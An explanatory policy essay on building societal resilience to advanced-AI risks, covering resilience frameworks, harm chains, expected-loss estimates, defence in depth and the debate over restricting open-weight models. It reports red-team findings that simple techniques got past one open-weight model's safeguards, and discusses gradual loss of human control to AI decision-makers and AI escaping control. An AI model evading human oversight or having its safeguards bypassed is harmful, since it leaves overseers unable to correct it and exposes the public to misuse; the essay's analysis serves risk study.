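# Building societal resilience to risks from advanced AI, from individuals to international bodies

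## What resilience to AI risk means

Societal resilience to AI risk is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm from general-purpose AI. It matters most where safeguards on the AI itself fail or don't exist. It includes what hospitals, employers, governments and ordinary people can do. The concept draws heavily on older research on ecosystems and natural disasters, but researchers have only recently applied it to AI and do not yet share a vocabulary.

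General-purpose AI means models and systems that can do many kinds of tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or ranks search results. A model is the trained program, and a system adds other parts to it, such as a chat window. Large language models, which generate text and code, are the most familiar example. Developers also build them into agents that can use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

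Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review that governments set up after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, sort the risks into three families. Malicious use is deliberate harm, as when a criminal group uses a model to write code for a cyberattack. In a malfunction the AI fails to do what its developer or user intended, for example by giving someone misleading advice. Systemic risks come from the way widespread use changes behaviour, organisations or whole markets, and falling demand for people starting out as writers would be one. (The European Union's AI Act gives "systemic risk" another meaning: a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. An AI-assisted biological attack can therefore be a systemic risk in EU law and malicious use in the Report.)

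### The four functions

In this literature, a shock is a harmful event or rapid change that strains normal functioning. The *International AI Safety Report* groups resilience measures by how they address shocks. Resistance makes a shock less likely or less severe, absorption keeps critical functions going during it, recovery restores normal service afterwards, and adaptation changes society to make it less vulnerable to future shocks.

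Suppose criminals attack a hospital with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, after an AI agent helps them find a way into the network. The hospital already required staff to prove their identity twice when logging in, and its security team looked for weaknesses and patched them, but this resistance fails. In the absorption stage, the infected part of the network disconnects itself from the rest, and backup equipment keeps intensive care running. During recovery, technicians spend several days rebuilding patient records from offline copies the attackers couldn't reach, and nobody pays the ransom. Adaptation begins once the wards are back to normal, when the hospital tells a body that can warn others how the attackers got in, and the government gives hospitals a financial incentive to fix the same weakness.

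The Report accepts that its categories overlap. Dividing a network into segments helps the hospital absorb an attack, but it also limits the damage in advance, so it could count as resistance too. The categories overlap more when the shock is slow. For job losses, the Report suggests monitoring which occupations are at risk (resist), unemployment insurance and training partnerships (absorb), reskilling programmes (recover) and lifelong learning (adapt). It is hard to say where reskilling ends and lifelong learning begins, or when the shock is over.

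Writers also disagree about whether resistance belongs in the definition. The Report's chapter on resilience includes it, but the Report's glossary defines resilience as the ability to absorb, adapt to and recover from shocks. The wider definition is more useful to someone dividing a budget, because a hospital, for example, chooses between spending the same money on better log-ins or on better backups.

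### Upstream and downstream measures

None of the hospital's measures changed the attackers' AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) bases its framework on the distinction between adaptation measures like these and capability-modifying measures, which affect which AI capabilities developers create and who can get them. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse requests for malware, or offer the model only through an online service from which the company can remove abusers. Adaptation measures reduce the harm from AI capabilities without changing the capabilities or who has them. Capability-modifying measures can more plainly be called "upstream" and adaptation measures "downstream".

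Climate policy has the same division. Mitigation cuts net emissions of carbon dioxide to limit climate change, and adaptation adjusts society to the climate change that happens anyway, for instance by building sea walls. The two compete for money, and Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because AI's role in a harm is often far more indirect and unpredictable than carbon dioxide's role in a flood. Cars may be the closer precedent. While people continued to drive, pedestrian deaths in Britain fell, partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns.

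The distinction between upstream and downstream measures is not always clear either. The *International AI Safety Report* lists external audits that flag risks before a system goes into use among its resistance measures. If a company holds a model back because of such an audit, the audit has changed what AI is available, which makes it an upstream measure by the definition above. Most resilience measures are downstream, but resistance can include both kinds.

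Functions and measures describe what people do, but judging a whole country also requires describing its condition. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) adapts three terms for this from earlier resilience research. Vulnerability is the set of background conditions that make a society more likely to suffer harm from a given risk, such as heavy reliance on digital services in the case of cyberattacks. Coping capacity is the resources and systems available to respond and recover immediately after a shock, such as incident response teams. Adaptive capacity covers the policies and institutions that reduce risk over the medium and long term, including the training of future security specialists.

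The first two overlap. A shortage of hospital beds, for example, is both a background condition and a lack of means to respond. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm a shock would do if nobody responded, which would have removed the overlap. They dropped the idea because it would be hard to put into practice, a fair decision given that they wanted indicators an assessor could look up.

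The word "adaptation" has several meanings in this literature, which will confuse anyone who reads across it. The hospital's offline copies of its records show how much those meanings differ.

| Source | Term | What it covers | Where the offline copies belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernardi and colleagues | Adaptation | Every downstream measure, before, during or after the harm | Adaptation |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Adaptation | Only changes that reduce vulnerability to future shocks | Recovery |
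| Gandhi and colleagues | Adaptive capacity | Medium- and long-term policies, including those that make harm less likely | Coping capacity |

Bernardi and colleagues also use "resilience" differently from the Report. For them, it means the capacity to adapt, or how well a society can keep identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. In the Report, adaptation is one of four parts of resilience. "The country should invest in adaptation" can therefore mean anything from funding the whole downstream programme to funding a review after the event.

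### Older meanings

Alexander (2013), in *Resilience and disaster risk reduction*, traces the word "resilience" to the Latin *resilire*, to leap or rebound. In 1858 the Scottish engineer William Rankine applied it to steel beams. A resilient beam survives a load partly by being rigid and partly by bending, and Alexander traces the term's use in civil protection to this engineering sense. By analogy, a resilient society withstands a disaster through its strength and reduces the impact by adapting to the circumstances the disaster creates.

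The best-known scientific meaning of resilience comes from ecology. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, distinguished resilience from stability, which ecologists had tended to treat as one property. Stability is a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. Resilience is the ability to absorb change while keeping the same relationships between the system's parts.

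A system can be very resilient but not very stable, or the reverse. Holling's main example is the spruce budworm, an insect of the forests of eastern Canada. It is rare for long periods, but when the forest is mature and several dry years come in a row, its numbers explode and it destroys much of the balsam fir. The budworm population is therefore very unstable, but its outbreaks preserve the spruce and birch, which the fir would otherwise crowd out, and young fir grows back afterwards. The forest had been through six outbreaks since the early 1700s and was still the same kind of forest. By contrast, the fisheries of the Great Lakes gave large catches for years, then collapsed suddenly, and the fish did not return to their old numbers when the fishing eased.

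This distinction applies to AI better than most of the ecology does. A hospital whose computers have run without a fault for ten years has shown stability, but its nurses may not be able to run a ward on paper, because they may be out of practice after so long without needing to.

Disaster research has its own definition of resilience, and the wording has changed. The UN's *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* defines it as the ability to resist, absorb, accommodate to and recover from the effects of a hazard. *Resilience*, the current entry in the UN disaster office's (UNDRR's) terminology, adds "adapt to" and "transform". Both versions include preserving and restoring a society's essential structures, so the newer one covers transforming as well as restoring.

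### Going back or changing

Restoring a system can conflict with transforming it. If the hospital rebuilds last month's network exactly as it was, it also rebuilds the weakness that let the attackers in. Alexander thinks the ecological idea of a system that returns to balance fits disaster work poorly, because reducing the risk of disasters usually means changing how people live and build. Gandhi and colleagues find the same tension between coping, which preserves an existing system, and adapting, which may replace it. They add that advanced AI increases this tension because it also offers new protection against the threats it contributes to, such as AI-assisted cyber defence. A society that only returned to its previous state would forgo that defence.

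Returning to the previous state still has some value. Patients whose care is interrupted by an attack need that care restored. After a sudden shock, the sensible order is to restore the vital service first and then fix the weakness that exposed it, which is roughly the order of the four functions. After a slow shock, there may be no earlier state to return to. If a copywriter's job has disappeared, for example, retraining them for the same work would not bring it back.

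It also matters whose resilience is at stake. *From Metaphor to Measurement: Resilience of What to What?* (Carpenter, Walker and colleagues, 2001) defines resilience as the size of disturbance a system can tolerate before a different set of processes takes control of it. Resilience in this sense isn't always good. A polluted lake can be highly resilient, as *Community Resilience to Climate Change* points out, and so can a fraud ring that keeps operating after every arrest. One group's resilience can also come at another's expense. Our hospital might protect itself by sending its ambulances elsewhere, which would add to the strain on the hospital down the road.

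A claim of resilience also needs to name the threat. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, call resilience a relational concept, meaning that it is always resilience to a given threat. Offline backups, for example, don't protect against a faked phone call in the finance director's voice. They also recommend resilience because it prepares people for surprises that nobody specified in advance, which is in slight tension with the relational definition. The two positions can both be true if some resources, such as a practised incident team, are useful in many kinds of emergency. But a claim to have such resources can be tested only against a named threat, so "this country is resilient to AI" is too vague to check.

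### Robust models and resilient societies

Societal resilience is different from the robustness of an AI system, though people often confuse the two. The *International AI Safety Report* uses "robustness" for the property of behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including when malicious users try to make the system do harm. Robustness is a property of a single system, and the system's developer can work on it alone. A society full of robust models may still be fragile, because attackers can pick the one model whose safeguards somebody has removed, or because well-behaved systems interact in ways that no developer tested. Conversely, a clinic that can carry on by hand when its diagnostic software fails is resilient even if that software is not robust.

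Commercial usage makes the confusion worse. The journalist Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, collected views from more than 50 experts, who did not entirely agree on a meaning. A backup team took the phrase to mean restoring a system after an AI agent had corrupted or deleted something, while a security team took it to mean treating each agent as a new kind of identity. Both are worthwhile, but they concern a single organisation's own computers.

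Societal resilience has four levels. The individual level consists of people and households, such as someone who rings a relative back before sending money that a familiar voice has asked for. The organisational level includes hospitals, schools and firms, among them the deployers that use AI in their own work or offer it to others. The national level consists of governments, regulators and emergency services, and the international level covers agreements between states and the bodies that carry them out. Alexander observes that a lack of resilience at one level can undermine the others, and that a society's resilience is more than the sum of its members' inner strength. Weakness also spreads within a level. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work.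 It is contested which level should carry which duty.

### The burden-shifting objection

Some critics distrust the whole idea of resilience, partly because they think the word has become a buzzword. This complaint predates the AI debate. In 2013, Alexander cited several scholars who already suspected as much in disaster research. The term has since become popular in AI too. Woollaston reports that UK searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year, and that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to a leading AI developer, has promised $25 billion for work it describes as building societal resilience.

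The more serious complaint is that talk of resilience makes AI's course look inevitable and hands responsibility to the people downstream, who must then "adjust". Simons and colleagues set out this objection and note that technology companies have used the word in publicity for their philanthropy and in arguing against regulation. The objection has some force because a downstream measure, by definition, takes as given which capabilities exist and how they spread, although a small number of companies are deciding both. If everyone treats those decisions as unchangeable, hospitals and households that had no say in them will have to deal with the consequences.

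None of the researchers discussed here proposes resilience as a replacement for duties on developers. Bernardi and colleagues call it a complement, and they also recommend oversight of the leading AI companies, testing before release and the gradual release of new models. The *International AI Safety Report* treats resilience as one layer of defence in depth, the practice of stacking independent safeguards so that others remain when one fails, and stresses that AI's trajectory is not fixed. Holding capabilities constant is a way of finding out what else would help, and it doesn't rule out trying to change them, just as a doctor who treats lung cancer can still support a tobacco tax. Simons and colleagues go further and include companies' own conduct in their account of resilience. They argue that a firm that spreads AI agents through critical services makes everyone more vulnerable, and that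 it can offset some of this by giving customers the tools to notice and stop a failure.

The reply answers the objection to the concept itself, but it is weaker against the way governments and companies may use the concept, since two policies that complement each other on paper still compete for attention and money. Bernardi and colleagues also argue that upstream control will become harder as training gets cheaper, and a lobbyist could easily quote that as a reason to abandon such control. The Report finds little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI, so a government that relaxed its demands on developers in return for a resilience fund would be replacing an imperfect protection with a largely untested one.

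## Tracing a risk from AI use to harm

Before choosing a measure against a risk, somebody has to describe how the harm would come about. A threat model describes one particular route from an AI system to a harm. Bernardi and colleagues divide every such route into five steps:

1. **Development:** someone creates an AI system or capability.
2. **Diffusion:** the system or capability becomes available to various users.
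3. **Use:** someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, whether or not they mean to.
4. **Initial harm:** the use leads to a first harmful event.
5. **Impact:** that event has further consequences, such as deaths, lost income or damage to national security.

Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to a particular person. Suppose a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write such messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer (use). An employee falls for one, and the criminal gets into the company's confidential files (initial harm). The criminal then sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses, and more people die as a result (impact).

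Real events have far more than five steps, which can be grouped in several equally valid ways. Bernardi and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the use, harm or impact of most interest and working out the other steps from there. For example, a security team worried about break-ins would treat unauthorised access as the initial harm, then list the uses of AI that could lead to it and the impacts that could follow.

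In this framework, an initial harm is an event that would leave someone worse off, or violate their rights, if nobody did anything about it. It doesn't always lead to a bad outcome. For example, a worker who loses a job to AI has suffered an initial harm, but could still end up better off financially if compensation exceeded the lost wages.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Upstream measures act on development and diffusion. The other three steps are the target of downstream measures, of which avoidance reduces harmful use, defence reduces the initial harm from a given use, and remedy reduces the impact of a given initial harm.

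Avoidance can make an attack harder or less attractive. The arms manufacturer can make it hard for outsiders to find its employees' names and contact details, and the government can threaten phishers with prison. Although a prison sentence comes after the harm, the threat of one counts as avoidance because it influences people who are still deciding whether to attack.

For defence, the company can train its staff to recognise phishing, install software that flags suspicious emails and let only a few people open the most sensitive files. Remedies are less obvious, but the company could keep some false documents among the real ones to mislead a buyer. Governments could also give engineers less reason to work for the foreign state, because stolen documents are often of little use without the engineers' unwritten knowledge.

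*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language account of the framework, applies it to phishing that aims to steal money instead of secrets. Law enforcement and staff awareness still help, but the remedy is insurance or compensation for the victims, and false documents would be useless. A plan against "AI phishing" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which impact it is meant to reduce.

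### Three worked cases

Bernardi and colleagues apply the framework to three risks. They make no claim about how likely the risks are or how well the measures would work, so the cases are best read as demonstrations of the method.

The first is election manipulation, in which someone uses AI to impersonate politicians and target individual voters with false stories. The initial harm is that voters believe false things about the election, including when and where to vote. The impact is a result that doesn't reflect what voters want and a loss of trust in elections. Politicians can also dismiss real recordings as fake once people know how easy it is to fake one, an effect called the "liar's dividend".

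Avoidance here includes criminalising election interference, within the limits of free speech, and asking people to prove they are human before they open a social media account. For defence, the paper lists public awareness campaigns, tools that detect AI-generated content and records of where a photo came from and who edited it. Remedy means open investigations and, in extreme cases, running the election again, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done. A campaign that teaches voters to doubt recordings might protect them from fakes but also increase the liar's dividend. Records of a photo's origin carry less of this risk because they also help prove that real photos are real.

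In the second case, a terrorist group uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The initial harm is an outage or lasting damage to the infrastructure. States have already caused such harm without AI, for example by cutting off electricity in Ukrainian cities. The impact could include many deaths or even an international conflict. The paper's avoidance measures include international agreements to track and prosecute attackers. Defence includes using AI to find and patch weaknesses, and remedy includes backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid. The threat of prosecution may not deter these attackers, however. Bernardi and colleagues chose non-state groups partly because such groups may fear retaliation less than states do.

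The third case, gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, can happen without an attacker. Companies, governments and armed forces hand over decisions because AI seems to make them faster or better. As the AI's work becomes harder for people to check, these organisations rely on other AI systems to audit it. The initial harm is that AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale without effective human oversight. The impact ranges from biased decisions in criminal justice to, at worst, a permanent loss of human control over society.

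Avoidance could mean keeping AI out of certain roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new medicines. Defence includes requiring a person to take part in certain decisions, as a 2023 US bill proposed for nuclear launches. Remedy could involve a government agency removing a harmful AI decision-maker from its role.

This case fits the framework least well. The initial harm is a condition that develops over years, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a harm while the AI makes good decisions. Bernardi and colleagues also count research into making AI do what people want as defence, but that research changes the AI itself, so it looks more like an upstream measure.

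### How the chain fits the four functions

Avoidance, defence and remedy describe where a measure acts on the route to harm. They correspond only roughly to the four functions (resist, absorb, recover and adapt), which describe what a measure does before, during and after a shock.

| Type of measure | Nearest function | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Resist | Resistance can also include upstream measures |
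| Defence | Resist, sometimes absorb | Dividing a network into segments does both |
| Remedy | Absorb and recover | Compensation reduces a victim's loss without restoring any service |
| No single type | Adapt | Lessons from one attack help against the next, which is a new chain |

The match also depends on what counts as the initial harm. A hospital's backup generator is a remedy if the initial harm is a power cut, but a defence if it is the failure of a patient's ventilator. Under the four functions, the generator helps the hospital absorb the shock in both cases. The functions are therefore a more consistent way to label equipment, but the chain is better for finding measures nobody has thought of, because planners consider each step in turn.

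The paper that introduced the framework places some measures oddly. It lists detecting intruders in critical systems under avoidance, although the harmful use has already begun by then. It also lists shared incident reporting under remedy, although such reporting mainly benefits people who haven't been attacked yet.

### A cycle for adapting

Bernardi and colleagues deal with learning separately, in the repeating cycle behind their definition of resilience. The cycle's three steps are to assess risks, choose responses and carry them out.

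Useful information for the first step is available both before and after a model's release. Before release, reports of large training runs can show where new capabilities are likely to appear, and tests can show whether a model has dangerous ones. After release, usage data show where organisations are relying on AI, and incident reports show what has gone wrong. Early information gives people more time to act. For example, two US government research agencies invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected the spread of AI that could find software vulnerabilities.

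The second step may require inventing something, as car makers did with airbags. It also involves comparing how much each response would cost and how much it would interfere with beneficial uses of AI. Researchers can make these comparisons with models, controlled trials or natural experiments, in which circumstances happen to create comparable groups.

In the third step, governments and organisations put the chosen responses into practice, then expand, change or drop them depending on the results. Knowing what to do is often not enough, as when measures against smoking came decades after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues identify three obstacles: groups may not share an understanding of the problem, institutions may lack money or skills, and countries may fail to coordinate. AI makes all three worse because it changes faster than most institutions do.

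### Estimating the expected loss

The chain shows where measures could act, but a budget also requires some idea of how much each would help. A simple estimate for one kind of attack over a year is:

**expected loss = attempts × chance of initial harm × mean impact**

Each type of downstream measure reduces one of these factors. Avoidance reduces the number of attempts, defence reduces the chance that an attempt causes initial harm, and remedy reduces the mean impact of the attempts that do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked argument that a model's safeguards make it safe enough to release, describes societal measures in nearly the same way, but it covers only the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a successful attempt, not the number of attempts.

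Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% of them succeed and each success costs $500,000 on average. The expected loss from the 20 successes is $10 million a year. If AI lets the criminals make ten times as many attempts and nothing else changes, the loss rises to $100 million. The table shows two ways to bring it back down. All the figures are illustrative.

| Situation | Attempts | Chance of initial harm | Mean impact | Expected loss |
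|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 2% | $500,000 | $10 million |
| With AI, no response | 10,000 | 2% | $500,000 | $100 million |
| With AI, defence only | 10,000 | 0.2% | $500,000 | $10 million |
| With AI, all three types of measure | 4,642 | 0.93% | $232,000 | $10 million |

If defence alone must achieve the whole reduction, it must cut the chance of success by 90%. If avoidance, defence and remedy contribute equally, each factor must fall to a fraction *x* of its value, where *x*³ = 1/10. This gives *x* ≈ 0.46, a fall of about 54%. Three moderate improvements will often be easier to achieve than one drastic one, although that depends on what each costs.

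Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built more detailed versions of this sum for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes, and they broke each attack into stages with their own chances of success. They first estimated the risk with little or no use of AI and then how much AI would add, as the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), recommends.

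They found that the AI available at the time increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained most of the increase. AI helped attackers make more attacks and better ones, which is a reason not to rely on a single type of measure.

The numbers are weak evidence. Nine security experts estimated AI's effects for one scenario, and the team used language models to simulate experts for the other scenarios. Where the team could compare the two groups, the simulated experts often predicted much smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers than the human experts did. The human experts disagreed much more about these quantities than about the chances of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and AI has improved considerably since they made these estimates.

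Even with good figures, the simple sum treats the factors as separate, but criminals whose success rate falls may respond by making more attempts. It also hides the difference between frequent small losses and rare enormous ones. Twenty $500,000 thefts a year and a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster both have an expected loss of $10 million a year. Insurers can cover the thefts fairly easily, but the disaster might bankrupt them.

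### Defence in depth and common causes

No single safeguard is likely to be reliable enough, so defence in depth uses several. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates the idea with the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes in it. An accident happens only if the holes line up, so that every safeguard fails at once.

Adding layers of protection helps because their miss rates multiply. Suppose a hospital protects against phishing with an email filter, trained staff and software that detects intruders. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers without calculating how much each one helps, and presents this calculation as a starting point.

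The calculation depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose that in 5% of attacks a common cause defeats all three layers, perhaps because the attacker has stolen an administrator's password and can switch them off. If the layers fail independently in the other 95%, the overall failure rate is:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

That is about fifty times the original figure. A fourth layer with the same weakness would still leave the rate at about 5%. Reducing the common cause from 5% of attacks to 1% would lower the rate to about 1.1%, so the hospital would do better to protect the password than to buy another filter.

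Using different products doesn't guarantee that failures will be independent either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by the computer scientists Knight and Leveson in which programmers worked separately to write programs for the same task. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on hard problems. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. They used 23 models and three programming languages, but many failures still coincided.

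These experiments studied software, so they don't show how often a country's safeguards would fail together. But they do show that systems that seem different can still fail together. If the hospital's filter and its intrusion detector both run on the same AI model, or on two similar ones, a message that gets past one may well get past the other.

Physical equipment can share a weakness too. Hurricane Sandy cut off mains power to New York's Bellevue Hospital and also disabled its backup generators.

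### Failures that spread between sectors

A common cause damages several things at once. In a cascade, one failure causes another. Hurricane Sandy caused both kinds of damage, for example at the airports.

Newark airport reopened two days after the storm made landfall, but the airline staff mentioned earlier were missing because most public transport was still shut. *Airlines Begin a Laborious Comeback* (Brown and Drew, 2012) reported that Delta Air Lines had to fly in technology specialists and customer service agents from Atlanta. At Newark, customer service staff arrived late because there were no buses. An airline analyst quoted in *Returning to the skies after Sandy* (Vanek Smith, 2012) pointed out that if security screeners couldn't reach an open airport, no passengers could board.

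Airlines also had to bring back the aircraft and crews they had moved out of the storm's path. Planes were typically about 85% full in normal times, which left few seats for stranded passengers. The airports had runways, power and aircraft within days, but they had little spare capacity and depended on a subway they didn't control. The cascade was fairly mild, since Delta expected to be back to normal within about two days of reopening.

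Repairs depended on each other as well. In *Identification and Classification of Restoration Interdependencies in the Wake of Hurricane Sandy*, Sharkey, Nurre and colleagues searched newspaper coverage and found 96 reports of repairs in one system affecting repairs in another. In half of them, one job couldn't start until another had finished. The subway, for example, couldn't run test trains until it had electricity. Some dependencies ran in both directions. Electricity crews needed fuel for their vehicles, and petrol stations needed electricity or a generator to reopen. Because newspapers chose what to report, these cases are better evidence of the kinds of dependency than of how common they were.

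*Critical infrastructure interdependence in New York City during Hurricane Sandy* (Haraguchi and Kim, 2016) found that electricity did most to spread the damage between sectors. It also found that, in its later improvements, the city concentrated on protecting individual systems from direct damage and paid too little attention to the links between them.

The same links would matter in an AI-assisted cyberattack, because a pump without electricity stops whether a storm or a hacker cut the supply. An attack could be worse than a storm because the attacker can look for the system that most others depend on. Anyone using the five-step chain should therefore continue it past the first victim. The impact on an electricity company may be the initial harm to a hospital, and the hospital should also check which staff, fuel and outside services each measure in its plan relies on.

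### Slow harms and unknown risks

The method works best for attacks, which have a beginning and can be counted, and less well for harms that build up gradually. If employers slowly stop hiring junior staff because AI does their work, there are no attempts to count and no day on which the initial harm occurs. An analyst could treat crossing a threshold, such as a certain rise in youth unemployment, as the initial harm, but the choice of threshold would be partly arbitrary.

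It would also be hard to show that AI was responsible, since interest rates or a recession could produce the same rise. Waiting for proof could be risky. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harms are path-dependent, meaning that early events limit what is possible later. For example, widespread job losses could lead to social instability, which would be harder to deal with than the first stages of automation. The expected-loss sum leaves this out because it treats reversible and irreversible losses alike.

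A more basic limit is that people can trace only the threats they have thought of. Even experts on a system can underestimate how badly it might fail. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, describes a 2008 accident at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, in which an electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Engineers had analysed the risk of a helium leak, but the flow was far greater than in the worst accident they had considered credible. They then revised the scenario and changed the protective measures. They could do this because the accident was survivable and its physics was well understood, and neither is certain for a new kind of harm from AI.

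Societies can partly prepare without a list of threats. For example, an assessment of a society's general condition, of the kind Gandhi and colleagues propose, could show that a country's hospitals have no spare beds. This is useful to know even if nobody has predicted what would create a need for them.

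## Deciding how far to rely on resilience

A society can restrict a dangerous AI capability or prepare for its spread. Restriction, often called nonproliferation after the policy on nuclear weapons, is meant to keep the capability away from people who would misuse it. Governments and companies can track advanced chips, guard model weights (the trained parameters) against theft and build models that refuse harmful requests. Preparation includes patching software and keeping spare hospital beds.

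Most people in the debate want some restriction and some resilience, and disagree mainly about how long restriction can last and whether defences will be ready when it fails. The right balance also varies by threat, and a plan that works against fraud could be reckless against an engineered virus.

### Why restriction weakens with time

The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance keeps falling. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Running a model at a given level of performance also takes less hardware over time. *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 finding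 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI performance within a year or less.

Safeguards inside the model don't solve the problem, because some developers release models without any, and people who download an open-weight model can often strip them out cheaply. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In simulated attacks, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never got past Claude's. The testers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that the safeguards of an earlier version, GLM-5.2, didn't stop it from helping to build exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw).

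A developer can also lose control of a model it meant to restrict. Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company made it available to researchers on request.

Restrictions also block good uses. A model that knows less virology is less useful to a terrorist, but also to a medical student or a vaccine developer. Open weights also have benefits, which The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* discusses alongside the risks. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient data to a supplier, and no supplier can switch it off.

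The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), recommending resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks. They expect AI to remain a tool that people can control, and argue that if they are right, drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse. They also point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or phishing, so the main defence has to be elsewhere, such as in the recipient's email filter.

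*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Governments could partly enforce it because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. Once a misusable AI model has spread, there is no equally firm bottleneck, so a policy that relies on a single chokepoint is brittle.

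The 2025 essay describes what its authors consider the median outcome, without trying to assign probabilities to the others. Catastrophes mostly lie far from the median, so this forecast is a weak basis for policy on them. Someone could accept it as the most likely outcome and still want some restrictions in case it is wrong.

### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), accepts that AI could soon make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release new bioweapons, and that some people would try. She still thinks restricting such AI indefinitely would be ineffective and bad for freedom. She proposes treating the time lag between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

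Toner's argument depends on whether a policy is trying to control the most advanced systems or a fixed level of capability. The most advanced systems at any moment need enormous computing clusters, so a government can realistically track who builds them. But the ability to help a novice make smallpox is a fixed level of capability, and reaching it gets cheaper every year after someone first does. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

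She still supports restriction as a way to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, and she values the current practice of keeping new frontier models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. She also wants better forecasts, including trials that measure how much a model helps people make bioweapons, because earlier warning also lengthens the buffer. If nobody notices a capability until criminals are using it, there is no buffer, even if the capability spread slowly.

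Toner doesn't claim her strategy will definitely work. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she wouldn't "particularly like our chances". She also leaves out the risk of AI escaping human control. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of powerful tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

### The case for restriction

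Some harms can't be undone. A hospital can restore its records, but nobody can bring back people who died in a pandemic, and if people permanently lost control of AI, nobody would be able to correct it. Societies made cars safer by learning from many thousands of separate accidents, but they couldn't learn that way from one accident that killed millions of people.

Defence can also take far more work than attack, because a defender has to find and close every way into every machine, and keep doing so, while an attacker needs only one. The defender may not have time for this work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* argues that attackers can adapt faster than a hospital can. A hospital has to test an update before installing it on equipment that keeps patients alive, but a criminal whose attack fails can try again.

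Releasing a model's weights is also hard to undo, because nobody can recall the model from every computer that holds a copy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), quoted by The Decoder, calls the danger from open weights "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". This is a good reason to wait when the danger is uncertain, since a government that was too cautious can relax its rules later.

It is a weaker reason for a country acting alone. An American ban wouldn't have stopped the release of GLM-5.3, which comes from a Chinese company. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it.

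### How long defenders have

The lead time is the time between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it becomes available to many people. Researchers usually estimate it by measuring how much earlier a closed model, which people can use only through its developer, reached the same score as an open-weight model.

In October, Lee and Barry (2026) compared the cyber abilities of open-weight and closed models for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had a score that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

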